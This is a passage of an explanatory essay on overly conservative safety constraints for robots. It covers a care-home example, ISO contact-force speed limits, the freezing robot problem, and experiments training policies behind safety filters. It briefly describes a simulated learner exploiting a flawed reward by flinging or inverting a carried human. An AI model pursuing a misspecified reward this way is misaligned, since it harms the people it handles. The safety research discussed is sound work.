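# Overly Conservative Safety Constraints: Their Cost in Usefulness and Their Effect on Later Risk

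## The claim that keeping systems away from people makes them more dangerous later

A safety constraint is a limit on what a robot or another AI system may do, even when breaking the limit would help with its task. The bluntest constraints are blanket exclusions, which bar a whole class of situations, people or subjects without judging individual cases. For example, a factory puts its robot behind a fence, or a developer removes every text on dangerous viruses from a language model's training data. Such a constraint is overly conservative if it also forbids conduct that would have been acceptably safe. Critics argue that it makes the system less useful, and that the system may do more harm once the constraint is lifted because it has had no practice with what was excluded.

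Suppose a care home buys a robot to carry laundry. The manager lets it use the corridors but forbids it to come within a metre of any resident, and it hurts nobody for two years. The home then buys its successor, from the same maker, to help residents out of bed, which starts with putting an arm behind the resident's back. From the first robot's two years of work, the maker has learned very little about what happens when a resident grabs the robot's wrist in fright, or when a resident's knees give way halfway up.

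Lost usefulness is the easier complaint to prove, because it appears from the first day and doesn't depend on what happens to the robots later. The home's laundry robot can't bring a towel to a bedside, and in a narrow corridor it can't pass a resident at all. In industry, the Oregon company Agility Robotics makes a human-shaped robot named Digit for warehouses and factories. The company's *Built for the Real World* explains that every Digit in the field worked inside a "workcell", a set of physical barriers between it and the staff. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), those barriers limited the tasks that Digit could take over from people, and the company's chief business officer complained that nobody can fit 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls.

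The complaint about later risk is a prediction, and it is much harder to establish than the complaint about lost usefulness. It also depends on how robots learn.

### How a robot learns, and from what

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action from its sensor readings. Engineers used to write these rules by hand, but increasingly computers learn them, often through reinforcement learning. The system tries actions, a formula gives the results a numerical score (the reward), and the training procedure shifts the policy towards actions that scored well.

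This is learning by trial and error, and the errors can be grotesque. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Into My Arms*, trained a humanoid robot in simulation to lift a person from a bed and carry them around an obstacle to a wheelchair. For comparison they also trained a plainer learner, whose reward for the carrying part counted only how close the body got to the chair. They ran that version five times. One run carried the simulated human upside down by the ankles, two launched the human into the air, one flipped the human through a full circle, and one did the job. (The researchers' own method, which pays the reward for carrying only while the robot stays close to the body, carried the human in much the same way in every run.)

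Problems arise when the setting in which a system's policy takes shape differs from the one in which it is deployed, among the people and things it is there to serve. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, gives the example of a cleaning robot that learned its work on factory floors and then moves to an office. It has never seen a pet, so it may try to wash one with soap. The paper adds that learned systems in unfamiliar settings are often highly confident when they are wrong, so the robot may not slow down or call for help.

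Engineers can put a safety filter between a robot's policy and its motors. The filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces unsafe ones before the robot carries them out. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes an early version. A standard learner of the time made on the order of a million catastrophic mistakes in training, such as jumping off a cliff. Researchers used human-supplied examples to train a second network to spot such actions and override them. It prevented every catastrophe in simple settings and a significant fraction in more complex ones. The care home's metre rule could work in the same way, with a filter that halts the wheels whenever a resident comes too close. Experimenters have since tested what the policy itself learns behind such a filter.

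### The argument from isolation

In 2017, the robotics paper *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, by Held, McCarthy and colleagues, raised this concern about the common practice of keeping a robot in an isolated space while it learns, so that it can't break anything important. The paper objects that if people are going to work beside the robot, the isolated space would probably contain no people and so would not represent the place where the robot has to operate. This mismatch could lead to "unexpected and possibly dangerous behavior".

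Their remedy was to limit the robot's strength around people at first. If the worst possible damage is proportional to the torque (turning force) of the robot's motors, then the expected damage is at most proportional to p × T, where p is the share of moments in which the robot breaks a safety condition and T is the cap on torque. The algorithm keeps this product within a chosen limit D. After each round of practice, it makes a pessimistic estimate of p for the next round and sets T to D divided by that estimate. In their simulations D was 0.5, so a robot that might be unsafe at every moment could use at most 0.5 newton metres, and it could use the full 3 only once the estimate of p fell to one in six. They then had a real robot swirl a cup full of almonds for a little over eight minutes. Over five repeats it spilled 7.8 almonds on average, against 18.2 for a robot with no torque cap.

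That is decent evidence for raising a limit gradually, but it doesn't show whether isolation is harmful, because nobody compared a robot that had learned alone with one that had learned among people. Held and colleagues started from the premise that isolation is harmful and supported it with an example. They were also writing about training spaces, whereas the care home's robot is already at work. Their point applies to the metre rule only if two years of laundry count as a long stretch of isolated training for the successor.

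Spelled out for the care home, the argument has four premises:

1. The exclusion removes experience. The metre rule withholds something that the successor will need.
2. Nothing safer can replace that experience: no simulation, mannequin, remote operator or set of recordings will do instead.
3. The exclusion will later be lifted or fail. At some point the robot, or its successor, does come within a metre.
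4. The extra harm then exceeds the harm that the rule avoids now.

Later risk is a reason to drop the rule only if all four premises are true. Even someone who finds each premise quite likely should be careful about accepting the conclusion. If the first has an 80 percent chance of being true, and each later one has an 80 percent chance given that those before it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent.

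Keeping a robot away from people may remove less experience than it seems to. From two metres away, the laundry robot's cameras can still record how residents stand, turn and stumble, if the home allows it and the maker keeps the recordings. Agility Robotics' engineers learned from running Digit behind barriers. In one early design, the robot fell over when it lost its connection to the external safety controller, and after more time in the field the company added an onboard controller and a controlled stop. The barriers did rule out experience at close quarters, which is the kind that matters for lifting someone out of bed. But if the successor's maker uses nothing from the laundry robot's years of work, the rule has not put the successor at a disadvantage.

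The premise about substitutes has changed the most since 2017, because robots can now train around stand-ins for people. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), a simulated robot arm learned to reach its targets around a moving human whose movements came from motion-capture recordings of real people. (Those people had no robot beside them, so the recordings can't show how somebody flinches from one.) Miller and colleagues had a real robot lift a 15-kilogram medical mannequin from a bed into a wheelchair, using movements from a policy trained only in simulation. Replaying the same movements sometimes failed, though, and a mannequin doesn't reach out and grab as a person might. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected the difficulty of simulating human behaviour to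 push training out of the simulator and into the real world. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), by Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, describes a middle way, in which robots do the parts of a task they handle reliably while human operators watch and step in at the hard moments. The policy then improves on the data from that work.

The premise that exclusions get lifted is the easiest to believe. In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot built to work near people without barriers, and the company names retail, healthcare and eventually the home as later markets. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and describes the same move from controlled industrial sites into everyday life, with safety standards lagging behind the technology. In China, Beijing Daily's *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活”* (2026) covers a two-armed care robot that moved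 a person from a mock care bed to a chair during a contest in a retirement community. The robot was still a prototype that its maker had previously tested only in the laboratory.

But the risk depends on how the maker removes the exclusion. Digit 5 has new sensors and software for detecting people, and Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes it stepping aside, standing still or dropping to its knees as someone approaches. A maker that builds a replacement safeguard before removing an exclusion has dealt with much of the danger that the argument predicts. It is more worrying if a care home buys a lifting robot because its laundry robot had a good record, since that record is not evidence that the new robot can lift safely.

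As for the last premise, the metre rule can still have been right even if a successor is more dangerous than it had to be. If the rule prevents six falls among residents in two years and leads to three extra falls afterwards, it was the safer choice.

### Exclusion from people, from actions and from knowledge

The metre rule keeps a robot away from people. Other exclusions work differently, and the four premises fare differently with them.

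An exclusion from actions limits what a system can do without removing it from its surroundings. The home robot in *Autonomously Learning to Visually Detect Where Manipulation Will Succeed* (2012) could use only a few classes of movement, in parts of the home that its users had marked as safe. Its arm gave way under pressure, and touch sensing determined when it stopped. Within those limits it kept learning in a real home, and could have done so for as long as it stayed in service. The torque cap of Held and colleagues is also an exclusion from actions. A care home could similarly let the laundry robot come close to residents while capping its speed and force. The robot would occasionally bump into people gently, but it would collect much of the experience it misses under the metre rule.

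Developers can keep knowledge from a language model by removing chosen material from its training text, a practice known as data filtering. This exclusion is lifted when a developer trains the next model on the missing material or a user pastes it into the conversation, rather than when someone removes a physical barrier. It is also less clear what could substitute for reading about a poison than what could substitute for lifting a patient. Results about robots behind barriers therefore can't settle anything about filtered language models, or the other way round.

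### The case for blanket exclusions

The great merit of the metre rule is that anybody can check it. A night nurse can see whether the robot is too close, and an inspector can read it off the log. Checking Digit 5 is much harder, because it requires finding out whether the robot notices a person in bad light or one crouching behind a trolley. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, said in the new constitution it published for them in January 2026 that firm rules make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, but that people or models can apply such rules badly in situations nobody foresaw. Under the metre rule, for example, the laundry robot backs away from a resident who has fallen and is reaching for it to pull herself up. Anthropic relies mostly on judgement and keeps hard limits for a few high-stakes matters. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*,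 by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage explaining that Anthropic sets these limits around Claude's ethics mainly because its attempt to instil good values might fail.

A fence also works without a list of everything that might go wrong, because at a metre's distance it hardly matters which failure occurs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that hard-coded safety moves, such as a robot helicopter climbing whenever it gets too close to the ground, work well when the possible failures are few and the designers know them all. Such moves don't work well near frail people.

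Blanket exclusions are also hard to argue around. In *Absolutist AI*, the philosopher Barrington (2023) defends constraints that forbid certain acts however much good they might seem to do. If an AI system concludes that it should kill millions of people, it is so much more likely to have gone wrong than to have found something its makers really would want that a flat ban will improve its behaviour. Barrington grants that no simulation fully captures the real world, but counts this in favour of bans, because they still hold when a system has learned something terrible from a faulty simulation. The ban also does little to limit learning, since such acts are almost never right.

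This is a strong argument for a narrow ban and a much weaker one for the metre rule. Coming close to a resident is very often the right thing to do, so a robot's tendency to do it isn't a sign of a fault, and the rule deprives the robot of useful experience. Ray and colleagues' constraint against physically striking a human is a better candidate, since it applies whatever job the robot has. The care home could carry that constraint over unchanged from the laundry robot to its successor, but not the metre rule, because a robot can't lift a person from a metre away.

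The residents are frail, some of them can't give meaningful consent, and they did not move into the home to help train a robot. Learning by trial and error requires errors, and what the plainer learner did to its simulated human is a good reason to have those errors happen somewhere else. Miller and colleagues would keep their own, better robot away from patients for now. To hold a 50-kilogram person, each shoulder motor would have to supply about 375 newton metres, but the motors are rated for 220. More fundamentally, a typical neural-network policy comes with no guarantee that a small change in the situation won't produce an unsafe action. Barring that robot from lifting patients in 2026 is a blanket exclusion, but it is not overly conservative.

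## When a limit on a robot is stricter than safety requires

A robot that is switched off hurts nobody and, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) point out in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, would comply with the safety standards for robots that work among people. A limit can therefore keep everyone safe and still be a bad limit. Judging it also requires knowing what the robot could have done safely without it.

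### What "overly conservative" means

Engineers who build safety filters can work this out exactly. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a failure set, the set of all situations that must never occur. Suppose that for the care home's laundry robot, failure means touching a resident. Some situations are not failures yet but lead to one whatever the robot does, so a situation includes the robot's speed as well as its position. If the robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it needs v²/2 metres to stop from a speed of v, which is half a metre at 1 metre per second. A robot moving that fast towards a seated resident 30 centimetres away, with no room to swerve, will hit her.

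The largest safe set contains every situation from which the robot can avoid failure indefinitely if it acts well. Oh and colleagues count an action as safe if all its possible outcomes are in this set.

A constraint is overly conservative if it forbids a safe action in at least one situation, and too loose if it allows an unsafe action in at least one situation. A perfect constraint would forbid every unsafe action and allow every safe one. The most conservative constraint possible is to switch the robot off permanently.

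The metre rule is too strict for slow robots and too lax for fast ones. A robot moving at 0.2 metres per second could stop within 2 centimetres, yet the rule forbids it to be half a metre from a seated resident. A robot moving at 2 metres per second needs 2 metres to stop, yet the rule doesn't make it brake until it is 1 metre away. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) makes the same criticism of filters that react only to an obstacle's distance.

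The definition leaves people to decide what counts as a failure and which outcomes count as possible. If any touch counts as a failure, a robot has almost no safe way to work at a bedside. Counting only injuries leaves it many safe ways, nearly all of which the metre rule forbids. Oh and colleagues require the chance of failure to be exactly zero, but a resident standing nearby could always lurch into the robot's path, so that requirement would leave very few safe actions around people. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tolerance instead. The robot predicts how much safety margin an action would leave, and goes ahead only if the margin should stay above zero in all but a small, chosen share of cases. "Acceptably safe" then means safe in all but that share of cases, which somebody has to choose and defend.

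Even after those decisions, engineers can rarely compute the largest safe set. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), the computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the robot's state. A robot on a flat floor needs four, two for position and two for velocity. Dividing each into 100 steps gives 100 million combinations. An arm with seven joints needs fourteen quantities, which gives 10²⁸ combinations.

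Engineers therefore settle for smaller sets that they can prove safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) shows the effect in a simulation of a vehicle passing a round obstacle, which is simple enough that the largest safe set can be computed. Two of the filters approved a move only if the vehicle could begin its emergency manoeuvre at once or almost at once, so they rejected many situations in which it could safely have continued for a while and switched later. A third filter searched for the best moment to switch and let the vehicle continue in visibly more of these situations. Some excess strictness therefore comes from the need for a proof, and better mathematics can reduce it without testing robots around people.

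### How ISO turns a pain threshold into a speed limit

The best-known limits for robots that may touch people come from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with staff. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2016, and in 2025 carried the contact limits over unchanged into an annex of a full standard, ISO 10218-2. The limits apply to robots that keep moving near people and might bump into them. They are meant to prevent pain, so no collision may press on a part of the body harder than the force at which it starts to hurt.

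A robot can't choose the force of an accidental collision, but it can control its speed beforehand. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit from the force limit in four steps:

1. Take the force limit for the body part, F_max.
2. Treat the flesh as a spring with stiffness k. A spring compressed until it pushes back with force F_max holds F_max²/2k of energy, so this is the most energy the flesh can take up before it hurts.
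3. Work out how much energy the collision puts into the flesh. A robot with mass m_R hits a body part with mass m_H at speed v. The flesh compresses until both are moving at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is m_R v/(m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy missing at that moment has gone into the flesh. It equals ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H).
4. Set the two energies equal. Then ½μv² = F_max²/2k, and so v_max = F_max/√(μk).

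Whether the robot and the person then bounce apart makes no difference, because the force has already peaked.

The masses in the formula are effective masses, or how heavy the robot or body part feels to whatever collides with it. For the robot, ISO adds half the mass of the moving parts to the full mass of the load. An arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts that is carrying 2 kilograms of towels therefore counts as 10 kilograms.

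Suppose this arm hits a resident in the chest. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces ISO's values for the chest: a force limit of 140 newtons for sustained pressure, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. ISO doubles the force limit to 280 newtons for contact of less than half a second, because flesh tolerates a brief load better. The reduced mass of the arm and chest, μ, is 10 × 40/50, or 8 kilograms, so the speed limit is 280/√(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 metres per second. At that speed, the resident's chest absorbs about 1.6 joules and compresses by 11 millimetres.

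Suppose the maker can't be sure that the contact will be brief. The 140-newton limit then applies, and the permitted speed halves from 0.63 to 0.31 metres per second. If the resident might have her back against a wall, the maker can treat her body as immovable, which raises μ to 10 kilograms. That precaution alone lowers the permitted speed from 0.63 to 0.56 metres per second, and both together lower it to 0.28. If the robot can't distinguish a chest from a face, the limit for faces applies, because faces are stiffer and more sensitive, and ISO allows no doubling for them. Even if the resident is free to recoil, the permitted speed is then about 0.14 metres per second. Reaching 60 centimetres across a bed takes about one second at 0.63 metres per second and more than four at 0.14.

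### What cautious assumptions cost

Zanella and colleagues made this kind of calculation for a commercial arm, the Franka Emika Panda, throughout its reach. An arm's effective mass, or how heavy it feels, varies with its posture and direction. Their baseline uses the effective mass for each posture and direction, and assumes a brief contact with a person who can recoil. The table gives their results for a blow to the back or shoulders as cautious assumptions replace those in the baseline.

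| What the robot's controller assumes | Speed limit (metres per second) | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Effective mass for each posture, brief contact | 1.77 | 100% |
| ISO's fixed effective mass | 1.01 | 57% |
| The person may be pinned | 0.87 | 49% |
| Fixed mass, and the person may be pinned | 0.48 | 27% |
| Fixed mass, and the blow may land on the face | 0.15 | 9% |
| Fixed mass, and the blow may land on the face of someone pinned | 0.10 | 6% |

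These are calculated speed limits, not measured losses of output. An arm that spends most of its day gripping things and waiting for people would lose much less than 94 percent of its usefulness. Still, an arm that moves at 10 centimetres per second is too slow for a lot of work.

Whether a limit of 0.10 metres per second is overly conservative depends on what the robot can sense. If its cameras reliably distinguish a shoulder from a face and detect a wall behind the person, the limit prevents a great deal of safe movement. The limit is about right for a robot without such cameras, which may be about to hit the face of someone who can't move away. Zanella and colleagues say that most industrial installations lack this kind of sensing, partly because it isn't reliable enough yet and partly because small firms prefer something simpler and cheaper. In those installations, the way to recover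 the lost speed is to improve the robot's perception, since raising the limit without better sensing would make the robot more dangerous.

Makers can also soften the robot's contact with people, which lets it move faster. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi wrote a controller that makes an arm yield as a lighter arm would. In the chest example, halving the arm's effective mass to 5 kilograms would raise the speed limit from 0.63 to 0.84 metres per second, with no more force on the resident. Padding may help too. Zanella and colleagues explain that ISO's force limits assume a contact area of no more than about one square centimetre, and that spreading the same pressure over twice the area would permit twice the speed. A robot carrying something with a narrow edge has to move more slowly, because the contact area is smaller.

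### Too strict for one person and too loose for another

ISO's method can understate the danger as well as overstate it. When a hand is trapped against a table, ISO lowers the force limit to 140 newtons but keeps a formula that assumes the hand can recoil, with an effective mass of only 0.6 kilograms. For the 10-kilogram arm, this gives a speed limit of 0.68 metres per second. If the hand can't move, the same force limit allows only 0.16 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues recommend using the formula for an immovable body part whenever someone might be trapped.

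Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that the specification ISO/TS 15066 defines brief and sustained contact inconsistently, so engineers can read it in several ways. For example, when an arm hits a trapped hand and quickly retracts, the contact is brief, but the hand can't recoil. For one commercial arm, the most permissive reading allowed a speed of 1.25 metres per second, and a stricter one allowed 0.28. They didn't test the higher speed because they expected the force to exceed their gauge's 500-newton limit.

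At the lower speeds, Kirschner and colleagues drove four commercial arms into the gauge, which stood in for a hand or a back that couldn't move. The limit for the hand was 280 newtons, but one arm produced 427. The limit for the back was 420 newtons, and another arm produced as little as 147. The formula was too loose to be safe in some of the hand tests and needlessly strict in most of the back tests. Engineers can measure the forces in each installation instead, but Kirschner and colleagues estimated that this takes more than five hours for a modest set-up, and a factory has to repeat it after every change.

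The force limits rest on thin evidence. According to Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, they are preliminary estimates from older literature. Only the pressure limits come from the study of 100 healthy adults to which Zanella and colleagues largely trace ISO's thresholds. To replace the force limits, Behrens and colleagues tested 112 healthy people of working age. They pressed a probe against the volunteers' bodies or struck them with a pendulum, a little harder each time, until the volunteers reported slight pain. For the breastbone, they propose limits of 80 newtons for sustained pressing and 110 for an impact, compared with ISO's 140 and 280 for the chest. Using 110 newtons lowers the speed limit in the chest example from 0.63 to 0.25 metres per second.

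Even at those force limits, about three quarters of people feel some pain, because Behrens and colleagues set each limit at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, as ISO did for pressure.

On the other hand, none of their volunteers suffered even a slight injury, and they cite early findings that bruising starts at about three times the force at which pain starts. They ask whether a limit based on the onset of pain is worth the loss of productivity. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, argue that it isn't. They pressed a probe against 40 healthy men in their twenties. The breastbone typically began to hurt at about 50 newtons, and the men could bear about 246. Minor bruising was rare, so Han and colleagues would base the limits on the most pain a person can bear. ISO's limit of 140 newtons lies between these two figures,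 so at least for healthy young men, it allows some pain but is stricter than preventing injury requires.

For care home residents, though, the onset of pain may be a poor guide to how easily they are injured. *Sex and age differences in mechanical, thermal and wetness perception* compared how much pressure older and younger adults could take before it hurt. The older group's threshold was about 20 percent lower at the heel and 18 percent higher at the base of the spine, with no significant difference at the breastbone. A resident with brittle ribs may therefore feel pain no sooner than Han and colleagues' volunteers did, but be injured at a much lower force. The gap between pain and injury that makes ISO's limits look too strict for the young man could be very narrow for her, though none of these trials measured it.

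ISO did not write the limits for the resident. CSA Group's *ISO/TS 15066:2016* (2016) explains that the specification covers only industrial robots, though its principles may be useful elsewhere. ISO (2025) excludes access by the public or by non-working adults from ISO 10218-2. The limits are also designed for collisions. Zanella and colleagues note that current standards give little coverage to continuous contact, such as guiding someone or carrying a load together, which can strain muscles and joints. Helping her out of bed involves this kind of contact, so a robot could obey every limit in the table and still hurt her.

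### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also be overly cautious because it predicts people's movements badly. Suppose the laundry robot meets a resident in a corridor two metres wide. Its software predicts where she could be in three seconds. She might drift to either side, so her possible positions fill the corridor. Every path forward could end in a collision, so the robot stops. If it had kept going slowly, she would have moved over by 30 centimetres, as she does for the nurses.

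*TASC* (2026), which presents a navigation method, explains that in dense crowds a planner that doesn't model how people make room comes to classify every forward path as unsafe. The robot then freezes or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and Trautman and Krause described it in 2010. The planner's rule against collisions may be reasonable, but it treats too many outcomes as possible, so standing still becomes the only action that looks safe. Standing still isn't always safe either, since a resident with a walking frame may have to squeeze past the robot.

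A robot's limits can be less strict if it assumes that people will cooperate, but that assumption can be wrong. ORCA, a widely used collision-avoidance method, assumes that each party does half of the avoiding. A resident who is confused or can't see well may do none of it, which makes the robot's path less safe than the robot calculated.

The problem was still open in 2026. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HiCrowd*, call it a key issue for robots in dense crowds. Their robot looks for a group of pedestrians going its way and follows them, while a short-range planner keeps it from hitting anyone. They tested it on recordings of real pedestrians, who could not react to it, and on simulated pedestrians who could. It froze less than the methods they compared it with, and was safer and more efficient.

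It is harder to say how well such methods would work among real people. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses a recent benchmark in which 20 simulated people walk around a 12-by-12-metre square, avoiding one another but ignoring the robot. This prevents a robot from scoring well by barging through and relying on everyone to jump aside. But the assumption that causes freezing, that nobody will make room, is then true in the simulator, so a robot that trains there can't learn how much room real people would give it. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) adds that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report tests at densities beyond those in training. The hardware trial in *TASC* used a physical robot but virtual pedestrians.

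The same problem arises when a robot works with one person. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that robots designed only to avoid contact may stop or back away so often that people can't work with them. They recommend testing whether a robot drops its unnecessary caution as it becomes less uncertain. The laundry robot would fail this test if it stayed still after the resident had walked past.

Freezing also illustrates the claim that strict limits withhold experience. A robot that stops whenever someone approaches can collect years of recordings of people walking around a stationary machine, but it will learn very little about how they behave around a moving one. A successor that has to move near people will therefore get little useful data from it.

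## What a robot learns when a safety filter blocks its mistakes

Researchers can test directly whether a safety filter deprives a robot of experience it needs. They train one policy with the filter and another without it, then switch the filter off and compare how often the two crash. They do this in simulation, where a crash does no damage and they can repeat the test a thousand times.

### How a control barrier function changes an action

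Many of these experiments use a filter built on a control barrier function. Engineers pick a quantity, h, that is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the edge of failure and negative beyond it. The filter prevents h from decreasing faster than α × h, where α is a constant the engineers choose, so the robot has to slow down as the danger gets closer.

For a robot driving towards a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, 0.4 metres per second at 40 centimetres and 0.1 metres per second at 10 centimetres. Even if it always drives at the limit, it never touches the wall. Starting from 2 metres away, it would still be about 10 centimetres away after three seconds.

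Suppose the policy outputs a velocity of 1 metre per second towards the wall when the robot is 40 centimetres away. The filter replaces this with the closest velocity that the rule permits, 0.4 metres per second. If the robot is also moving along the wall at 0.5 metres per second, the filter does not change that speed.

A small α makes the filter overly conservative, because it forbids approaches from which the robot could easily have stopped. A large α can make the filter useless, because the rule in this simple form assumes that a robot can change its speed instantly. From 3 metres away, the rule permits 3 metres per second, but the care home's laundry robot, which brakes at 1 metre per second squared, would need 4.5 metres to stop. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained policies behind a filter of this kind to control an object on a line, with a reward that pulled the object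 out of its safe zone. When α was 0.5, the object stayed inside in 99.95 percent of the runs in which staying inside was possible, and when α was 3, it left the zone in every run.

### Training behind the filter and running without it

Engineers have practical reasons to want a policy that can run without its filter. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) timed a filter that kept 20 robots from hitting one another. It needed the position and proposed movement of every robot, and it took 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available. Without it, each robot needed 0.6 milliseconds. Filters also depend on good estimates of where the robot and the obstacles are, which a walking humanoid's noisy sensors may not provide.

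In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured how a robot trained with a safety filter behaves once the filter is removed. The simulated robot had to cross a flat square to a goal without hitting the walls or round obstacles. The positions of the start, goal and obstacles changed each time. The robot received a reward for making progress and for reaching the goal, and lost a point for each collision. The researchers trained one policy with no protection, one behind a filter, one with an extra penalty for proposing unsafe movements, and one with both the filter and the penalty. They then tested each policy in 1,000 random environments.

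| How Yang and colleagues trained the policy | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with the filter reached the goal almost every time while the filter was on, so it had learned where to go. With the filter off, it failed in 61.3 percent of the environments, compared with 48.6 percent for the policy trained without a filter. The unfiltered policy had crashed during training and lost points for it, while the filter had kept the other policy from crashing. In this test, preventing crashes removed experience that the policy needed, as the argument from isolation predicts.

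The gap of nearly 13 points is far too large to come from the random choice of 1,000 test environments. But Yang and colleagues give one figure for each method, without the spread over repeated training runs, so retraining the policies could well change the size of the gap.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains why a filter can teach a robot so little, a problem it calls action aliasing. From 40 centimetres away, the filter reduces proposed speeds of 0.5, 1 and 3 metres per second to 0.4. All three proposals lead to the same movement and earn the same reward, so training does not favour the slightly unsafe proposal over the reckless one. According to Gadipudi and colleagues, common learning methods may even come to overvalue unsafe proposals, because the filter prevents their bad consequences.

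The problem remains when the filter is treated as part of the policy, so that the training procedure can calculate how each correction depends on the proposal. Near the wall, slightly different proposals produce exactly the same corrected speed, so the calculation returns zero in the direction the proposal needs to change. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm this way than when they treated the filter as part of the robot's surroundings, although the right remedies closed the gap.

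### What a penalty can replace

The penalty that Yang and colleagues used gives the three proposals different scores again. It adds the amount by which a proposal exceeds the speed limit to a second term, which grows from zero to a maximum of 1 with the size of the filter's correction. From 40 centimetres away, with the researchers' settings and before they scale the penalty against the other rewards, the penalty is 0.14 for proposing 0.5 metres per second, 1.36 for proposing 1 and 3.6 for proposing 3. The robot moves at 0.4 metres per second in every case, but the penalty now falls as the policy's proposals get closer to the limit.

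Training with both the filter and the penalty raised the success rate in tests without the filter from 38.7 to 92.7 percent. The filter contributed very little to that figure, since the policy trained with the penalty alone reached 91.9 percent, a difference too small to be reliable in 1,000 tests. But the filter prevented collisions during training and sped up learning. It also seems to have made the policy more robust. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's movement, the success rate fell by 1 percentage point for the policy trained with both and by 4.3 points for the one trained with the penalty alone.

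The argument about later risk assumes that nothing safer can replace the missing experience, and the penalty is evidence against that. It corrects the robot as a crash would, without the crash. But somebody has to write down h so that a computer can calculate how wrong each proposal was. That is easy for the distance to a wall, but nobody knows how to do it for how close a resident is to panicking. The penalty also replaces the missing experience only partly, since the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty still failed in 7.3 percent of the environments when the filter was off, about seven times as often as when it was on.

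In other experiments, a penalty did much less. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes game-playing agents that trained with a shield, a filter that blocks moves according to a model of the game. Some lost 100 points for every blocked move. After 270,000 rounds of training, each agent played 1,000 games with the shield off. The agent that had trained without a shield outperformed all the others, including those that had been penalized.

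A flat penalty may be part of the reason. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents often did better when the penalty grew with the size of the correction than when it was constant or absent, and experiments on real quadrotor drones later confirmed this. But a fixed penalty is still a clear signal that the blocked move was bad, so I don't expect how the penalty is scaled to explain everything.

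Missing training examples are another likely cause. A filter that works never lets the robot come close to a collision, so the training data contain no examples of how to get out of one. A language model trained on filtered text similarly lacks examples of whatever its developer removed. A penalty can't help the robot much here, because it applies only in situations the robot reaches. When Gadipudi and colleagues trained a standard learner behind a filter and then removed the filter, it collided in 98 percent of episodes. They also tried Yang and colleagues' combination of filter and penalty. With one robot and four obstacles, there were collisions in at most 4 percent of episodes. With three robots and four obstacles, there were collisions in 5 to 67 percent of episodes, depending on how the robots moved and how much they could sense, and no more than about 12 percent of the robots reached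 their goals.

Their own remedy is to train the policy to copy the filter. A computer makes up situations in which robots are about to hit something and calculates what the filter would do in each, so no robot has to get into those situations, even in simulation. When tested without a filter, policies trained this way had no collisions in 1,800 episodes on robots that sensed only their immediate surroundings. Policies that received a view of the whole scene did worse, with collisions in 7 to 8 percent of episodes in the hardest setting. The researchers also flew up to five small quadrotors with these policies.

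For robots that can change speed instantly, they proved a limit on how far an imperfect copy can let the robot leave its safe zone. If the policy never exceeds the filter's speed limit by more than a certain amount, the robot never goes past the edge of the zone by more than that amount divided by α. In the wall example, a policy that is at most 5 centimetres per second too fast goes at most 5 centimetres too far, however long it drives. A safety margin of 6 centimetres would therefore prevent every collision.

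An engineer can also withdraw the filter slowly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns that an agent relies too heavily on its shield if the shield is removed suddenly, and proposes applying it with a probability that declines over time. The agent then makes some mistakes and loses points for them, while the shield still blocks most of the others. This is a sensible way to train a simulated robot, but each of those mistakes could injure someone if a real robot were trained this way beside a frail person.

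None of these simulations includes a person, which is their main weakness as evidence about care homes. Yang and colleagues also tested their combined method on a real humanoid robot, which ran without a filter. It walked around obstacles even when its commands would have driven it into them, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where a policy trained without the method stumbled. They reported no success rates for these demonstrations, and the obstacles were simple shapes that the software treated as cylinders.

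### When the filter stays on

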